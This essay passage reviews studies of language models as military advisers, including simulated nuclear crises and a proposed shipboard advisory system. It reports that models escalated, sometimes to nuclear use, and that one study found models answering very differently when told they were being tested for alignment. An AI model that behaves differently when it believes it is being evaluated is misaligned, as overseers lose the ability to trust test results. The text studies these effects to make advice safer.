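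Other uses are further from combat. Oliverio (2026) reported in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that a military version of ChatGPT became available in August for work with controlled unclassified information. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises faster planning at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe, though faster planning doesn't necessarily produce better plans.

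There is much less public evidence about other countries. CSIS lists NATO allies among Maven's users, but this doesn't establish that they use its language models for recommendations.

All these uses involve planning, intelligence or choosing targets. None of the announcements describes a ship's crew asking a language model whether to query, warn or shoot at an approaching aircraft.

### Early simulations, with and without people

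Researchers have mostly tested language models in simulated international crises. *Escalation* in these studies means moving towards greater force or a more serious threat.

Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models make decisions for invented nations in simulations that included cyberattacks and invasions. Another model described the consequences of their decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated early on, although peaceful actions remained more common, and that most of them occasionally chose a violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues (2025) later found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

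To find out whether models escalate more than people do, researchers have to give both the same crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with teams of experts simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the game, the teams advised a US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, choosing from 21 actions over two rounds. The researchers ran 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up.

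The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the human teams in how often they chose 16 of the 21 actions. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The models and the teams may still have differed on some of these actions.

All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI-enabled weapon choose targets automatically. The study therefore gives no single figure for how often the models chose stronger steps than the experts.

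Written orders sometimes had surprising effects. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect US personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding them to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire on Chinese vessels. GPT-4 became less likely to recommend two of the options for holding fire, but no more likely to recommend any other action. Including priorities in a briefing therefore doesn't ensure that a model will weigh them as the commander intended.

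The simulated players also did not really disagree with each other. Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their decisions, and Lamparth and colleagues call the tone of their discussions a "farcical harmony". A captain who asked one of these models to simulate a sceptical staff officer might therefore have received little useful criticism.

### Payne's nuclear crises

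*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) put more recent models through a much longer test. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. It had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

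The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose all-out war. The simulation occasionally replaced a player's move with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and this happened to GPT-5.2 after it had already chosen very high levels of escalation. Each model made only 14 appearances in the tournament, counting both sides when it played itself, so the gap between 86% and 64% is only three games and could easily be due to chance.

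The models never chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest action they chose was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of their choices. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 seemed much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons when it faced a deadline. It used them in all eight of its appearances with a deadline and in one of its six without. Models usually escalated through the intermediate steps, but in one game with a deadline GPT-5.2 went from conventional operations to an expanded nuclear campaign in a single turn, skipping both nuclear signalling and a limited nuclear strike.

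The effect of deadlines matters for a graduated response because every action window has a deadline. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may have caused some of the change. A clearer test would give a model the same scenario of an approaching aircraft with and without a countdown.

Payne's simulation had no human players, so it can't show whether experts would have escalated less. One side had to win, and some scenarios included a warning that backing down could cost players their allies. These conditions may have discouraged concessions.

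### The same question, asked again

Models seem much more restrained when they make a single decision than when they play a long contest. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, about half of them crises. The researchers changed the country and added sentences to the scenarios to produce 9,514 questions. They asked each model every question five times, shuffling the options, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

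In the crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. Almost all of these were threats, and every model, including GPT-5.2, chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The figures aren't directly comparable with Payne's, because a model has many chances to use nuclear weapons during a game but only one in each answer. Still, they suggest that the set-up matters as much as the model.

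The models' answers often changed when a question was repeated. All five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave five matching answers 25% of the time, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Consistency doesn't necessarily imply caution, since Gemini also chose to use nuclear weapons more often than any other model.

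The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. A ship's system would need a similar test, in which an aircraft's nationality changes but its behaviour stays the same.

Sentences describing a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points. They had smaller effects on GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 and no significant effect on the other five models. The language of the prompt can also matter. Jensen and colleagues report that *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found some models much less likely to recommend a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

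### One sentence about being tested

Mentioning a test in the prompt may also change a model's answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. In each scenario, five factors were either high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost.

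Half of the prompts began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing.

The sentence also changed which facts counted most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian victims did not clearly increase overall.

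If the prompts in a naval evaluation mention a safety test, the model may recommend waiting more often than it would on a real watch. The resulting lower escalation scores don't necessarily mean better advice, since a crew under attack has a duty to defend the ship.

### How far this applies to a ship's crew

A model playing a national leader decides whether to threaten or attack another country, whereas a ship's crew usually needs to find out what one aircraft is doing and may have only a few minutes. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios offered no option to request more information, which is often the best early step in a graduated response. A model might do better with that option, or it might recommend the same query repeatedly until time runs out.

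The studies are more useful as evidence about reliability. An adviser that changes its answer when someone adds a sentence or asks again could do the same when advising on an approaching aircraft. None of these studies tested a short list of naval steps, so it is unknown how often this would happen with one.

The model's job also matters. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, argue that criticism of one type of military AI doesn't always apply to another. A model that summarises radio messages for a watch officer may be useful even if it is bad at choosing the next step, though it could still mislead the officer by leaving out an important message.

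### The case for constrained advice

Supporters of these models can reply that a ship's adviser doesn't need to choose from every possible action. Payne's models could start a nuclear war because the simulation offered that option. A ship's system could restrict the model to steps the captain has authorised and leave each decision to a person. Lamparth and colleagues' results offer some support, since even older models often matched experts when both chose from the same list.

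A fixed list of options also resembles how military staffs work. Jensen and colleagues note that planners usually prepare several courses of action for a commander to compare. To see what a fixed list leaves out, they repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises.

Models proposed 40 alternatives across all the subjects in that sample. For 28 of them, at least one of two reviewers thought the alternative was closest to the option the model usually chose. The proposals often combined listed options or added conditions. On a ship, the equivalent might be "prepare to engage, but only if the aircraft passes 20 miles without turning". A list without conditional steps could force a model to choose something too weak or too strong.

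Restricting a language model's options doesn't make it choose well among them. The models Jensen and colleagues tested had only five options in each crisis and still contradicted themselves. A shipboard language model that could recommend only a query, a warning, the use of fire-control radar or an engagement might still recommend engaging too soon.

An authorised option may also be unwise. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike might still divide a coalition or alienate people whose help it needs. Summers wants allied governments to agree now which judgements must remain human, and to use AI to improve oversight as well as speed.

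### Making the advice safer

An ordinary program could list the steps that the rules and the remaining time allow, and the language model could recommend one and explain why. The program would discard any answer that wasn't on the list. The list should always include waiting, gathering information and returning to a lower step. It should also include "none of these", which would alert the officer that the plan may not fit the contact.

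If a model were required to give evidence for its recommendations, software could check some of that evidence automatically. For example, if the model recommended engaging an aircraft because it was descending, the software could compare that claim with the recorded altitude and reject it if the aircraft was climbing. A claim such as "the pilot is ignoring us" would be harder to check because it depends on whether the pilot could hear the warning. A model can also cite accurate facts that don't justify its recommendation.

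To measure a model's consistency, Jensen and colleagues recommend asking each question several times, shuffling the options, changing the country involved and reporting refusals. Five runs are enough to reveal an unstable model but may miss a rare mistake. If a model recommends firing in 10% of its answers to a question, there is a 59% chance that five runs won't show it. A 95% chance of seeing it requires 29 runs.

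A system could also ask the model the same question five times during an encounter and use the most common answer. If the answers are independent and each has an 80% chance of being right, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance and the wrong answers all agree, the majority will be right 32% of the time. Showing the officer that the answers differed would be safer, if there is time to read them.

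The most useful test of a model against experts would give the model and military officers the same contacts, information and authorised steps. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) applies this approach to geopolitical simulations, measuring how often models choose the same action as people and whether their choices are more or less severe. Severity matters because, when an officer would issue a warning, a model that recommends a second query disagrees much less than one that recommends firing a missile.

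Experts may disagree, as they did over warnings in the TADMUS evaluation, so researchers should report the range of expert answers. Researchers should also include encounters in which they know whether the aircraft was hostile, so that they can measure accuracy as well as agreement.

Braga and colleagues propose testing a future prototype in a simulated joint exercise. They would measure the time it saves, how well its recommendations match those of experts, whether it supplies complete evidence, and how well it resists attacks. They would also record how long people take to approve recommendations and how often they reject them. The exercise should also include deliberately wrong recommendations, because a low rejection rate could mean that people are approving recommendations out of habit.

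Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, as Scientific American notes, so officers who have learned to spot one model's errors may miss another's. The Pentagon replaced the model in Maven within months, and Chupilkin warns that companies can change the models they offer online without notice. A navy would therefore need to keep the same version on its ships and repeat the tests before installing a new one.
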